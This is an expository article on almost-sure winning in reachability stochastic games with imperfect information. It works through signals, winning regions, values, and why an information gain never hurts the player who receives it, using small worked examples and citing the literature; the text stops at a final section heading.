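# Almost-sure winning in stochastic games with imperfect information: what changes when one player learns more

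## The game, what the players see, and what it means to win

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest played in rounds. In each round, the game is in some state and the players choose actions. The state and the actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. In the version the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied in 1953, both players see the current state and every past action. In games with imperfect information, a player may see the state only in part, or not at all, and may never learn what the opponent did.

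Game theorists call this model a repeated game with signals. Computer scientists came to it through formal verification, which tries to prove that a program or machine behaves correctly whatever happens around it. One player represents the program and the other its environment. Information can be imperfect because a controller reads the state of a plant from sensors of finite precision, or because two processes each have private variables that the other cannot read.

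The simplest goal in such a game is reachability. One player, the reacher, wants play to visit a target state at least once, and the other, the avoider, wants play never to visit one. (Most papers call them player 1 and player 2, or Eve and Adam.) More information never hurts the player who receives it. If the avoider can win with probability 1 from some position, it still can however much the reacher learns, but the reacher may no longer be able to win with probability 1 from a position once the avoider learns more. The reason depends on exactly what each player sees and what counts as winning.

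### The rules of play

Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, describe a game by a finite set $K$ of states, a set $T \subseteq K$ of target states, finite sets $I$ and $J$ of actions for the reacher and the avoider, finite sets $C$ and $D$ of signals for the same two players, and a table of probabilities $p(c,d,l \mid k,i,j)$. Think of a token that sits on one of the states. One round goes like this:

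- The token is in state $k$. The reacher picks an action $i$ and the avoider picks an action $j$, at the same moment and without seeing each other's choice.
- A random draw produces a signal $c$ for the reacher, a signal $d$ for the avoider and a next state $l$. The triple $(c,d,l)$ comes up with probability $p(c,d,l \mid k,i,j)$.
- The token moves to $l$. The reacher learns $c$, the avoider learns $d$, and neither learns anything else.

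Because one draw produces all three items, the signals can reveal as much or as little about the state as the modeller likes. If $c$ always names the new state $l$, the reacher has a perfect sensor. If $c$ names $l$ nine times in ten, he has a faulty one, and if $c$ never varies, he is blind. By convention, each signal also records the player's own last action, so players remember what they did. The convention matters because players who randomise with an outside device and never see which action came out can need vastly more memory. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) also study such players in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*.

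Before the first round, the token's starting position is drawn from a distribution $\delta$. Both players know $\delta$ but may not know the outcome. In *On Values of Repeated Games with Signals*, Gimbert, Renault and colleagues (2014) also let players receive a signal at this point, before anyone has moved. A model without this initial signal can reproduce it by adding an opening round in which the actions have no effect.

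Other papers model hidden information differently. Gripon and Serre (2009), in *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information*, divide the states into classes, separately for each player, and a player sees only the class of the current state and his or her own actions. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2001), in *On the MaxMin Value of Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, assume that both players always know the state but do not see each other's actions. The model with signals covers both cases if the signals are chosen suitably. It also covers games in which the players take turns, since the table can ignore one player's action in some states.

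### Two small games

Two examples show most of the effects information can have. In the *room game*, the token is in one of two rooms, $u$ and $v$. The avoider must play $a$ in $u$ and $b$ in $v$, and a mistake sends the token to the target. The reacher's only choice comes after a correct move in $u$, when it decides whether the token stays there or goes to $v$. Both players know that play starts in $u$.

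| Token in | Avoider plays | Reacher plays | Token goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $a$ | stay | $u$ |
| $u$ | $a$ | go | $v$ |
| $u$ | $b$ | either | target |
| $v$ | $b$ | either | $u$ |
| $v$ | $a$ | either | target |

The two players still move simultaneously. In each round, the reacher chooses "stay" or "go" as the avoider chooses an action, and his choice has no effect if she errs. He needs no sensor, because he knows where play began and remembers his own choices, which together determine the current room while the game lasts. An avoider who sees the room plays the right action forever. If she can't see it, she will make a mistake with probability 1 against a reacher who randomises well.

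In the *door game*, the reacher is the player who needs to see where the token is. A fair coin flip puts the token in $x$ or $y$, and he does not see which. He then opens door $a$ or door $b$. Door $a$ leads to the target from $x$, door $b$ leads to it from $y$, and the wrong door leads to a trap with no exit. The avoider has no decisions to make.

### Strategies

A strategy for the reacher assigns a probability distribution over his actions to each finite sequence of his signals, and a strategy for the avoider does the same with her signals. Once both know $\delta$, these strategies are functions $\sigma : C^* \to \mathcal{D}(I)$ and $\tau : D^* \to \mathcal{D}(J)$, where $C^*$ is the set of finite sequences from $C$ and $\mathcal{D}(I)$ is the set of probability distributions on $I$. Imperfect information enters only through this dependence on signals. If two courses of play give the reacher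 the same signals, he must use the same distribution over actions in both.

A player may need to remember earlier observations to win. *Games with Imperfect Information*, by Doyen and Raskin, gives an example in which the player sees which of two states the token passes through. The next observation is the same for both routes, but the right action depends on which route the token took. The player can be sure of winning by remembering the previous observation, but not by acting on the latest one alone.

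A pure strategy always prescribes a single action, without randomising. Carayol, Löding and Serre (2015), in *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games*, show that this restriction can prevent a player from winning. Their game has one live state and two actions per player. If the players choose the same action, the token stays put, and if they choose different actions, it moves to the target. The avoider can copy any pure strategy of the reacher move for move, so the token never leaves. If the reacher instead flips a fair coin in every round, the actions differ with probability 1/2 each time, whatever the avoider does, and the chance that the token has not reached the target after $n$ rounds is $2^{-n}$.

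(Some game theorists have the player pick a whole pure strategy at random before play begins. Gimbert and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of Harold Kuhn, this amounts to the same thing as randomising along the way, provided that players remember their own past actions.)

### Beliefs and better information

The belief of a player is the set of states that the player's signals so far leave possible. If the reacher's belief is $L$ and he then receives signal $c$, which records his action $i$, his new belief contains every state $l$ for which

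$$p(c,d,l \mid k,i,j) > 0 \quad \text{for some } k \in L,\ j \in J,\ d \in D.$$

This formula ignores how likely each state is. A state belongs to the belief even if the token occupies it with probability one in a million, or if only a foolish move by the opponent could have led there. A smaller belief is better for the player who holds it.

The players' beliefs usually differ. For example, suppose the avoider in the room game cannot see. She plays $a$ in the first round, knowing it is right, and her belief becomes $\{u,v\}$. The reacher knows whether the state is $u$ or $v$, unless the game has already ended in his favour.

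A game is *one-sided* if one player sees all the states and actions while the other sees only part of this information, and *two-sided* if both see only part. One-sided games suit controller design, where the engineer assumes as a worst case that the environment sees everything. In the journal version of their paper, Chatterjee and Doyen give an example that needs the two-sided model, the design of protocols for exchanging digital signatures fairly. Each party in such a protocol has variables that the other cannot see.

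What does it mean for a player to learn more? Carayol and colleagues call Adam more informed than Eve if he can tell apart any two states that she can. That compares two players in one game. An *information gain* compares one player in two games, an old and a new one. Say the reacher's signals come from $C$ in the old game and from $C'$ in the new one, where the table is $p'$. He has an information gain if some function $f : C' \to C$ turns new signals into old ones so that, for all $c, d, l, k, i, j$,

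$$\sum_{c' :\, f(c') = c} p'(c',d,l \mid k,i,j) = p(c,d,l \mid k,i,j).$$

The avoider's opponent can work out from each new signal what the old one would have been, and if he ignores the extra information, he is playing exactly the old game. The states, actions, transition probabilities and avoider's signals stay the same. The definition for the avoider is the same with the roles swapped.

These conditions exclude many changes that people would casually call better information. Replacing a thermometer with a camera is not an information gain if the temperature can't be determined from the picture. Adding a sensor that takes a move to use doesn't qualify either, because it changes the moves. A sensor whose beep the opponent can hear is also excluded, because it changes her signals. In the door game, letting the reacher see the token before he chooses is clearly an information gain, because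 $f$ sends both "$x$" and "$y$" to the blank that was his old signal.

### Sure, almost-sure and positive winning

Fix the starting distribution $\delta$, a strategy $\sigma$ for the reacher and a strategy $\tau$ for the avoider. Together they determine a probability $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}$ on infinite plays, and so the probability that play ever visits $T$. Three grades of success follow for the reacher:

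- $\sigma$ is *surely winning* if every play consistent with $\sigma$ visits $T$. Consistent plays include all those that chance, the opponent and his own randomising could produce, however improbable.
- $\sigma$ is *almost-surely winning* if $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}(\text{visit } T) = 1$ for every $\tau$.
- $\sigma$ is *positively winning* if $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}(\text{visit } T) > 0$ for every $\tau$.

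The definitions for the avoider are the same, with the players' roles exchanged and "visits $T$" replaced by "never visits $T$". A player wins from a start in a given sense if they have a strategy that is winning in that sense.

A single strategy must succeed against every reply, including one that the opponent designs knowing the whole strategy. In the matching game above, the reacher can beat any given pure strategy of the avoider in the first round with a pure strategy that plays the other action, but no single pure strategy of his beats them all. Randomising helps him because the opponent cannot foresee the results of his coin flips. Her reply must also be a strategy that depends only on her own signals, so giving her more signals gives her more replies.

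Chatterjee and Doyen remark that checking pure replies is enough. Once the reacher's strategy is fixed, the avoider plays against chance alone, so randomising gains her nothing.

Sure winning implies almost-sure winning, which implies positive winning. The first implication does not reverse, because in the matching game the play in which the coins agree forever is consistent with the reacher's strategy but has probability zero. Doyen and Raskin give another example, with hidden states. Three coins lie on a table, two of them heads up, and the player is told only how many heads there are. Each round the player names a coin for the opponent to turn over, after which the opponent may secretly swap the other two. Three heads wins and three tails loses. No pure strategy wins surely. But the player can name a coin at random and, if it was the wrong one, name it again to turn it back. Each two-round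 attempt succeeds with probability 1/3, so the chance of not having won after ten attempts is $(2/3)^{10}$, under 2%, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

For the avoider, the top two grades, sure and almost-sure winning, coincide. Suppose that her strategy $\tau$ is almost-surely winning but some play consistent with it hits the target in round $n$. Let the reacher choose all his actions uniformly at random. Each of the finitely many choices and random draws up to round $n$ then matches that play with positive probability, so the whole sequence occurs, and the play hits the target, with positive probability. This contradicts the assumption. The argument fails for the reacher because he loses only on infinite plays, and an infinite play can have probability zero.

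For games in which both players see the state, *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) defines a player's almost-sure *winning region* as the set of states from which that player has an almost-surely winning strategy. When states are hidden, the region has to be a set of beliefs instead, as the door game shows.

### The door game solved

Suppose the reacher does not see the coin and opens door $a$ with probability $q$. He reaches the target with probability

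$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12 ,$$

whatever $q$ is. So the start is positively winning for him. It is also positively winning for the avoider, since with probability 1/2 he ends in the trap. Neither wins almost surely.

If he can tell $x$ from $y$, he opens with $a$ in $x$ and $b$ in $y$ and wins surely. With this extra information, his winning region includes a start from which neither player could previously win with probability 1.

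For a reacher without sight, the belief $\{x\}$ is surely winning because he can open $a$, and $\{y\}$ is surely winning because he can open $b$. But $\{x,y\}$ is not even almost-surely winning, because no single plan works for both states. So a list of the single states he can win from is not enough to determine whether he can win when he doesn't know which of them the token is in.

### Only the possible starting states count

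Suppose the coin is loaded and lands on $x$ 99 times in 100. If the reacher opens $a$, he reaches the target with probability 0.99, but he still does not win almost surely, and the same is true for any bias short of certainty. In every reachability game, whether a start is almost-surely winning depends on which states have positive probability under $\delta$, not on how large those probabilities are.

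The proof is one line. Write $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{k}$ for the probability when the token starts in $k$, while the players go on using the same functions of their signals. Then

$$\mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}(\text{visit } T) = \sum_{k \in K} \delta(k)\, \mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{k}(\text{visit } T).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of numbers no greater than 1, so it equals 1 exactly when every number with positive weight is 1. If $\sigma$ makes the average 1 against every $\tau$ under one set of positive weights, it also does so under any other weights on the same states, even if some of them are zero. Positive winning doesn't depend on the exact weights either, as long as the set of possible states stays the same, because the average is positive exactly when some number with positive weight is positive.

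For this reason Bertrand and colleagues can call a set of states $L$ winning, meaning that the uniform distribution on $L$ is winning. Any other distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the states in $L$ is winning exactly when the uniform one is.

### The value of a game

The loaded coin did change something, namely how often the reacher succeeds. The *value* of the game measures that. It is the probability of reaching the target that he can guarantee, up to an arbitrarily small error, and that the avoider can hold him to:

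$$\sup_{\sigma} \inf_{\tau} \mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}(\text{visit } T) = \inf_{\tau} \sup_{\sigma} \mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}(\text{visit } T).$$

The two sides can differ for some kinds of goal. Gimbert and colleagues describe a game with a long-run payoff, in which neither player observes anything, where the left side is −1/2 and the right side is 1/2. For reachability, they prove that the two sides are always equal, whatever the signals. If the game stops after $n$ rounds, it is a finite game, which has a value. The probability of having visited the target can only grow with $n$, which is enough to extend the equality to the unlimited game. The door game without sight has value 1/2 with a fair coin and 0.99 with the loaded one.

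"Value 1" and "almost-surely winning" are different conditions, as are "value above 0" and "positively winning". Hide-or-Run, an old game that Carayol and colleagues reuse, shows both differences. A runner (the reacher) wants to get home, and a thrower (the avoider) has one snowball. Each round he hides or runs while she waits or throws. If he hides and she waits, they play another round. If he runs and she throws, he is hit and never gets home. In every other case he gets home.

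The runner can run with some small probability $\varepsilon$ in each round. If she never throws, he eventually gets home. If she throws, he is running at that moment with probability only $\varepsilon$. So he gets home with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the value is 1. The thrower is still positively winning. She needs some chance of throwing in every round and some chance of never throwing. Suppose she throws in round $n$, if she still has the snowball, with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that she never throws. A runner who hides forever then fails to get home with probability 1/2. A runner who runs in round $n$ is hit with probability $1/(2n(n+1))$, which is 1/4 in round 1 and 1/220 in round 10. This probability is never zero, but he can make it as small as he likes by waiting, so her strategy guarantees her no fixed positive probability of winning.

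No algorithm can compute the value of these games in general. Chatterjee and Doyen recall that when players see only part of the state, it is undecidable whether the reacher can reach the target with probability at least 1/2, even when he is the only player. But Bertrand and colleagues proved that it is decidable whether he has an almost-surely winning strategy, and whether he has a positively winning one, even when both players learn about the state only through signals.

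## Why more information never hurts the player who receives it

A player who receives better information can always ignore it and play as before. This is almost the whole proof, but it depends on every part of the definition of an information gain, and some changes that look like gains don't satisfy the whole definition.

### Replaying an old strategy

Suppose the reacher has an information gain. His signals now come from $C'$, and a function $f$ turns each new signal into the old one. Take any strategy $\sigma$ that he could use before. In the new game he can translate every signal back and act as $\sigma$ prescribes:

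$$\sigma'(c'_1 c'_2 \cdots c'_n) = \sigma\big(f(c'_1)\, f(c'_2) \cdots f(c'_n)\big).$$

The avoider's signals still come from $D$, so she has exactly the strategies she had before. Write $\mathbb{Q}$ for probabilities in the new game. Then for every strategy $\tau$ of hers,

$$\mathbb{Q}^{\sigma',\tau}_{\delta}(\text{visit } T) = \mathbb{P}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}(\text{visit } T).$$

We compare the two games round by round, recording the states, the actions, the avoider's signals and the reacher's translated signals. Both games start from the same $\delta$. Suppose each record of $n$ rounds has the same probability in both games. The reacher's next action depends only on his translated signals and the avoider's only on her own, so, given the record, each action pair $(i,j)$ also has the same probability in both. In the new game, the probability that the token then moves from $k$ to $l$, she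 receives $d$ and his translated signal is $c$ is the sum of $p'(c',d,l \mid k,i,j)$ over all $c'$ with $f(c')=c$. By the definition of an information gain, that sum is $p(c,d,l \mid k,i,j)$, the probability in the old game. So the records of $n+1$ rounds also have the same probabilities in both games, and by induction so does the event that the target has been visited by any given round.

If $\sigma$ reaches the target with probability 1 against every $\tau$, so does $\sigma'$. The same holds for positive probability. For sure winning, translating the signals in any play consistent with $\sigma'$ gives a play consistent with $\sigma$ that passes through the same states, so both plays visit the target. Every start in one of the reacher's three winning regions therefore stays in that region when the reacher learns more.

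When the reacher learns more, the avoider's regions can lose starts but not gain any. A strategy $\tau$ that wins for her in the new game must beat every reacher strategy there, including every replayed $\sigma'$, so it already won in the old game. She also keeps every start from which she wins with probability 1. When the avoider learns more, the same proof works with the roles swapped. In the room game, she wins from $u$ once she can see the room, so $u$ leaves the reacher's region.

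### When a change is not an information gain

Without the function $f$, the reacher cannot replay $\sigma$, even if his new signals contain more information by some numerical measure. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) measures information by a number and proves that games generically allow some small change that raises this number while lowering the player's payoff, unless one restricts the changes allowed. Suppose the state in the door game also records the weather, which has ten equally likely kinds. A weather sensor gives the reacher about 3.3 bits about the state, while a sensor that distinguishes $x$ from $y$ gives him only 1. If he replaces the $x$/$y$ sensor with the weather sensor, his chance of reaching the target drops from 1 to 1/2.

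The proof also needs the avoider's signals to stay the same. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, have an example that easily becomes a one-round reachability game. A fair coin picks table 1 or table 2. The reacher chooses top or bottom while the avoider chooses left or right. On table 1, only top-left leads to the target. On table 2, top-left and bottom-right both do. Every other pair of choices leads to a trap. The value depends on who learns the result of the coin:

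| Who learns which table it is | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 |
| Reacher only | 1/2 |
| Avoider only | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/4 |

If only the reacher knows the table, he plays top on table 1 and bottom on table 2, and reaches the target half the time whatever the avoider does. If the avoider also knows the table, she plays right on table 1, so he can reach the target only on table 2, where she can hold him to probability 1/2. Announcing the table to both players lowers the value from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the reacher's own signals have improved. The announcement gives both players more information, and the proof does not establish whose gain matters more.

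### Extra actions

Suppose the reacher gets more actions, while the signals and the probabilities for his old actions stay the same. He can still play any old strategy by giving the new actions probability 0. Against such a strategy, the avoider sees only what she could have seen in the old game, so any reply of hers is equivalent to a reply in that game. His regions can therefore only grow and hers can only shrink, just as when he gets more information.

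A sensor can hurt the reacher if it beeps every round and the avoider hears it, because it beeps whether or not the reacher looks at the reading. If it beeps only when the reacher switches it on, then switching it on is an extra action, which cannot hurt him because he can leave the sensor off. The same holds for any extra action whose effects occur only when he uses it.

Giving a player a new action can also hurt the opponent more than giving that player information can. In the room game, the avoider wins surely when she sees the room. If the reacher gains an action that sends the token from $u$ straight to the target whatever the avoider plays, she loses in the first round, which no extra information for the reacher could bring about.

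This seems to conflict with a theorem in *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010). More information gives a player more strategies, and the theorem is a converse. Take two games written as tables of strategies and payoffs, where some players have more strategies in the second. Then there are two games with incomplete information that have exactly those tables, and the same players know more in the second. Information and ability are therefore formally equivalent. But the equivalence allows any payoffs, including negative ones. A player who bets one euro on a hidden coin expects to win 0 however he bets, because the possible loss cancels the possible win. If he sees the coin, he wins one euro, as though he had gained a new winning move. In a reachability game, a wrong guess at worst misses the target, so it cannot cancel a right one.

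### Bounding a two-sided game with two one-sided games

Two-sided games are hard to solve. When players see their own actions, Chatterjee and Doyen recall, deciding whether the reacher wins almost surely takes doubly exponential time in general, but only exponential time if the avoider sees everything. Chatterjee and Doyen use monotonicity to bound the harder problem with one-sided games. Start from a two-sided game $G$ and change it in two ways:

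- In $G_{\text{low}}$, the avoider sees every state and action, and the reacher sees what he saw in $G$.
- In $G_{\text{high}}$, the reacher sees every state and action, and the avoider sees what she saw in $G$.

Going from $G$ to $G_{\text{low}}$ is an information gain for the avoider, and going from $G$ to $G_{\text{high}}$ is one for the reacher. Writing $W$ for the reacher's winning region, of any of the three kinds,

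$$W(G_{\text{low}}) \subseteq W(G) \subseteq W(G_{\text{high}}).$$

If the avoider wins from a start in $G_{\text{low}}$, he also wins from it in $G$, so we don't need to work out what he can see. If he can't win from it even in $G_{\text{high}}$, no sensor will help him. Only the starts where he can win in $G_{\text{high}}$ but not in $G_{\text{low}}$ need further work.

The start of the door game is one of these, because the reacher wins it almost surely only if he can see the token, and letting the avoider see everything changes nothing. The room game with an avoider who cannot see also falls in the gap, but there the answer is different:

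| Does the reacher win almost surely? | $G_{\text{low}}$ | $G$ | $G_{\text{high}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door game, reacher cannot see | no | no | yes |
| Room game, avoider cannot see | no | yes | yes |

So when the bounds disagree, we cannot conclude anything about $G$ from them. An engineer who works with $G_{\text{low}}$ will never wrongly declare a controller safe, but would reject the second game even though the reacher has a winning strategy in it.

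Chatterjee and Doyen also found that the reacher may need far more memory in the more favourable game. With pure strategies, exponential memory is enough when he sees part of the state and the avoider sees all of it. When he sees all of it and the avoider sees only part, he may need a number of memory states that grows like a tower of exponentials. They call this surprising and perhaps counter-intuitive, but it does not conflict with the replay argument, because a pure strategy that wins in the unfavourable game also wins in the favourable one with the same memory. He needs the extra memory only for starts from which he could not win in the unfavourable game.

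### What is known about values

The same argument applies to the value of a game. If the reacher learns more, the supremum is over a larger set of his strategies while the infimum is over the same set of her replies, so the value cannot fall. This argument holds in every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, worked through an early example. Two firms are about to sell a new product. Firm 1 sets a low or high price, and firm 2 sees it before setting its own. The market is good or bad with equal probability. Total profit is 9 in a good market and 6 in a bad one whatever the prices, so the firms compete only over their shares. Firm 1 receives:

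| Firm 1's price | Bad market, firm 2 low | Bad market, firm 2 high | Good market, firm 2 low | Good market, firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| High | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Without information, firm 1 can expect 3.5 from either price. It then commissions a market study, and firm 2 knows about the study but not what it found. If firm 1 sets a low price in a good market and a high price in a bad one, its price reveals the finding. Firm 2 responds accordingly, and firm 1 gets 5 or 2, which again averages 3.5. Firm 1 does better if its price reveals less. If it prices low with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one, firm 2 can infer from a low price only that the market is good with probability 4/5, and from a high price that it is bad with probability 3/4. Firm 1 then averages about 4.05, so it profits from the study even though firm 2 knows about it.

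A player who acts on private information reveals it to the opponent, and how much that matters depends on how long the information stays useful. Pęski and Toikka (2014), in *Comparison of information in zero-sum stochastic games*, study games in which the maximiser sees a changing state every period and the minimiser never does. With two states and a symmetric process that tends to stay in its current state, the maximiser does at least as well in every such game when the state changes more often, because what the minimiser learned from the maximiser's earlier moves goes out of date sooner.

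How much more must a player know to be better off in every game? For a single decision maker, the statistician David Blackwell answered this in the 1950s. Say that source $A$ gives signal $s$ in state $k$ with probability $\pi(s \mid k)$, and source $B$ gives signal $s'$ with probability $\pi'(s' \mid k)$. Source $A$ is more informative if there are probabilities $Q(s' \mid s)$ such that

$$\pi'(s' \mid k) = \sum_{s} \pi(s \mid k)\, Q(s' \mid s) \quad \text{for all } s', k.$$

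$A$ is more informative than $B$ if someone who has $A$ can imitate $B$ by scrambling each signal at random, which game theorists call garbling. Blackwell proved that $A$ is at least as good as $B$ in every decision problem exactly when it is more informative in this sense. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) extended the theorem to repeated games in which one player receives a signal at the outset about which game is being played. Its new result is the converse, that if $A$ is not more informative than $B$, the player would do better with $B$ in some game.

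Garbling is more flexible than the function $f$, but it assumes that the player can randomise. In the matching game, the reacher wins once the two players choose different actions. If his signal after each round contains a private coin flip, the pure strategy of playing whatever the coin shows wins almost surely. If the signal is blank, no pure strategy wins almost surely. The two signals are equally informative by Blackwell's measure, since neither gives any information about the state.

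Comparing two situations is harder when both players have signals. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, gave the necessary and sufficient condition, which settled a problem that Gossner and Jean-François Mertens had left open in 2001. Situation $A$ is at least as good for the maximiser as situation $B$ in every zero-sum game exactly when some garbling of the maximiser's signals in $A$ produces the same joint probabilities as some garbling of the minimiser's signals in $B$. Sufficiency follows from monotonicity, because garbling the maximiser's signals in $A$ cannot raise the value, garbling the minimiser's in $B$ cannot lower it, and the two garbled situations are the same. Necessity is harder to prove, because whenever no such garblings exist, one must construct a game that the maximiser would rather play in $B$. Gossner and Mertens (2020), in *The Value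 of Information in Zero-Sum Games*, show that two situations have the same value in every game if and only if they are informationally equivalent.

Monotonicity is almost the only general law about the size of the benefit. Lehrer and Rosenberg show that when only one player is informed, any function that assigns a number to each way of dividing the states into distinguishable classes, and never falls when the division gets finer, is the value function of some zero-sum game. A first clue can therefore be worth nothing and a second a great deal, or the reverse. Value functions for a single decision maker must satisfy further restrictions. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* shows that when both players receive information, the value functions are those that rise with each player's own information and are concave in the conditional probabilities.

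None of these theorems determines a winning region. In Lehrer and Rosenberg's game with two tables, the value is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4 depending on who learns the coin's outcome, yet in all four cases each player wins positively and neither wins almost surely. In Hide-or-Run, the value is 1 although the runner cannot win almost surely, and extra information changes whether he can without changing the value. Suppose each round is split so that the thrower first decides in secret whether to throw, and the runner then decides whether to run. If the runner can see her decision, he hides when she throws, runs when she waits, and gets home in the first round. He now wins surely, but the value is still 1 because it does not depend on whether a single strategy attains it.

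### Games in which information hurts

Outside zero-sum games, a player can be worse off for receiving more information. In the standard example, two manufacturers of the same good each choose how much to produce. The price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one of them, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing her own, the leader produces 6. The follower's best response is 3, so the price falls to 3 and she earns 9, while the leader earns 18.

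The follower still has every strategy she had before she could see the leader's choice. She can produce 4 whatever she sees, and if the leader expected that, he would produce 4 and both would earn 16. But once he has produced 6, producing 4 would earn her 8 instead of 9, so she won't do it, and he knows that. As Bertschinger and colleagues put it, she cannot credibly ignore what she has seen.

The last step of the proof, from "she has more strategies" to "she does at least as well", fails in this example. That step compares what she can guarantee against every reply, but the 16 and the 9 are her profits when the leader acts in his own interest. Her guarantee is 0 whether or not she sees his output, because he could flood the market with 12 units and drive the price to zero. He doesn't, because his own profit would also be zero. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who acts in his own interest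 also minimizes her payoff, so her equilibrium payoff equals her guarantee. If he tried to exploit her new sensor, she could go back to her old strategy and receive at least what it always guaranteed.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, considers it a mistake to compare the equilibria of two separate games, because everyone in the second game knows that the player has been informed. He instead places both situations inside one larger game and refines that player's information while everyone else's stays the same. She then cannot be worse off at equilibrium. On this account, the follower loses because the leader knows she is watching. If she had used a hidden camera, he would still have produced 4 and she would not have been harmed. In the zero-sum pricing game, by contrast, firm 1 gained from the market study even though firm 2 knew about it.

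*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information helps both players, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who does not, or hurts both. It identifies zero-sum games as the only class that avoids these effects, and only under certain conditions. The game with two tables shows why some condition is necessary, because it is zero-sum and yet the reacher loses when the coin is announced to both players.

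## Why states that are safe for one player stay safe when the other learns more

A better-informed reacher still wins from every starting state that was winning before and may win from others, so the avoider's winning regions cannot grow. Her almost-sure winning region stays the same, because a strategy that is certain to keep the token off the target against a reacher who sees nothing is also certain to do so against one who sees every state, signal and move.

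To state this exactly, sum the table of probabilities over the reacher's signals:

$$q(d,l \mid k,i,j) = \sum_{c \in C} p(c,d,l \mid k,i,j).$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the avoider receives $d$ and the token moves to $l$, summed over everything the reacher might observe. The theorem is that if two games have the same states, targets, actions, starting distribution and $q$, then the avoider has the same almost-surely winning strategies in both, and therefore the same almost-sure winning region.

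The theorem covers every information gain for the reacher. It also covers losses, such as switching off all his sensors, and swaps, such as replacing his thermometer with a camera. An avoider who can't win almost surely against a reacher who can see therefore can't do so against one who can't see.

### Origins of the theorem

In *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) studied games in which one player sees part of the state and the opponent sees all of it. They noted that almost-sure and sure winning coincide when the first player's goal is to stay within a set of safe states. Bertrand and colleagues extended this to games in which information is hidden from both players. In a 2008 preprint, they noted that an almost-surely winning strategy for the avoider, the player trying to stay safe, is also surely winning. Bertrand, Genest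 and Gimbert published the results in 2009 in *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, stating in the abstract that the avoider can stay safe surely, not just with probability 1. A longer version appeared in the Journal of the ACM in 2017.

Udupa, Hemida and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs*, turned the remark into a lemma about what the reacher sees, and credited it to Bertrand and colleagues. In their game, a defender steers a system towards a goal while choosing which sensors to read, and an attacker who sees everything jams some of those sensors. The lemma says that the attacker's almost-sure winning region is the same whether the defender sees part of the state or all of it. They reason that no action of the defender can leave that region with positive probability, so knowing the state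 when he chooses makes no difference.

In this game, the attacker's region consists of exactly the states from which no path leads to the goal. Jamming changes what the defender observes but not where the system goes, so if any path leads from the current state to the goal, a defender who picks his moves blindly has some chance of following it. In their five-state example, the region is a single state that the system can never leave. No hidden sensor can help the defender there, and they use this fact when working out when to reveal one.

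### The proof

The first half of the proof extends the earlier argument that almost-sure and sure winning coincide for the avoider. If some play consistent with her strategy $\tau$ reaches the target, a reacher who picks his actions at random reaches it with positive probability. This reacher is blind, meaning he uses no signals, so any strategy that is almost-surely winning against blind reachers is surely winning.

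He doesn't need to randomise either. Suppose that the play hits the target in round $n$. The token starts in $k_0$, and in round $m$ the reacher plays $i_m$, the avoider plays $j_m$ and receives $d_m$, and the token moves to $k_m$. If the reacher writes the actions $i_1, \ldots, i_n$ on a sheet of paper before the game begins and plays them in that order, the game follows exactly this course with probability

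$$\delta(k_0) \prod_{m=1}^{n} \tau(d_1 \cdots d_{m-1})(j_m)\; q(d_m, k_m \mid k_{m-1}, i_m, j_m).$$

Every factor is positive, because the play is consistent with $\tau$, and there are only finitely many of them.

Now suppose the reacher sees the state, her signals, her past actions and even the action she has just chosen before he picks his own. She still draws her actions from $\tau$, and the table still determines what happens next. Whatever he does, each step of the play has positive probability under $\tau$ and the table, so the play is consistent with $\tau$ and misses the target. Knowing all her random choices in advance would not help him either. A strategy that is safe against this reacher is safe against any reacher who sees less, including the blind one, which completes the proof.

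In the room game, a list with a single action is enough. Suppose the avoider can't see the room. She has to play $a$ in the first round. If there is any chance that she plays $a$ in the second round, the reacher's list is "go", which puts the token in $v$, where $a$ is a mistake. Otherwise she plays $b$, and his list is "stay". So she has no almost-surely winning strategy, even against a reacher who observes nothing. If she can see the room and always plays the correct action, no list works, and a sensor wouldn't help him because no play works.

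Information helps the reacher choose among the plays that $\tau$ allows, but it does not add new ones. Bertrand and colleagues prove sure safety using the avoider's beliefs. She wins surely from a set $L$ of possible states if there is a collection of beliefs that includes $L$ and in which no belief contains a target. In each of these beliefs, she must also have an action after which every signal she might receive leaves her with another belief in the collection. The function $q$ determines how her beliefs change, so this condition does not depend on the reacher's signals. An avoider who sees the room can use the collection $\{u\}, \{v\}$. If she can't see it, her belief after the first round is $\{u,v\}$, and either action might then hit the target.

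### An avoider who wins surely has nothing to hide

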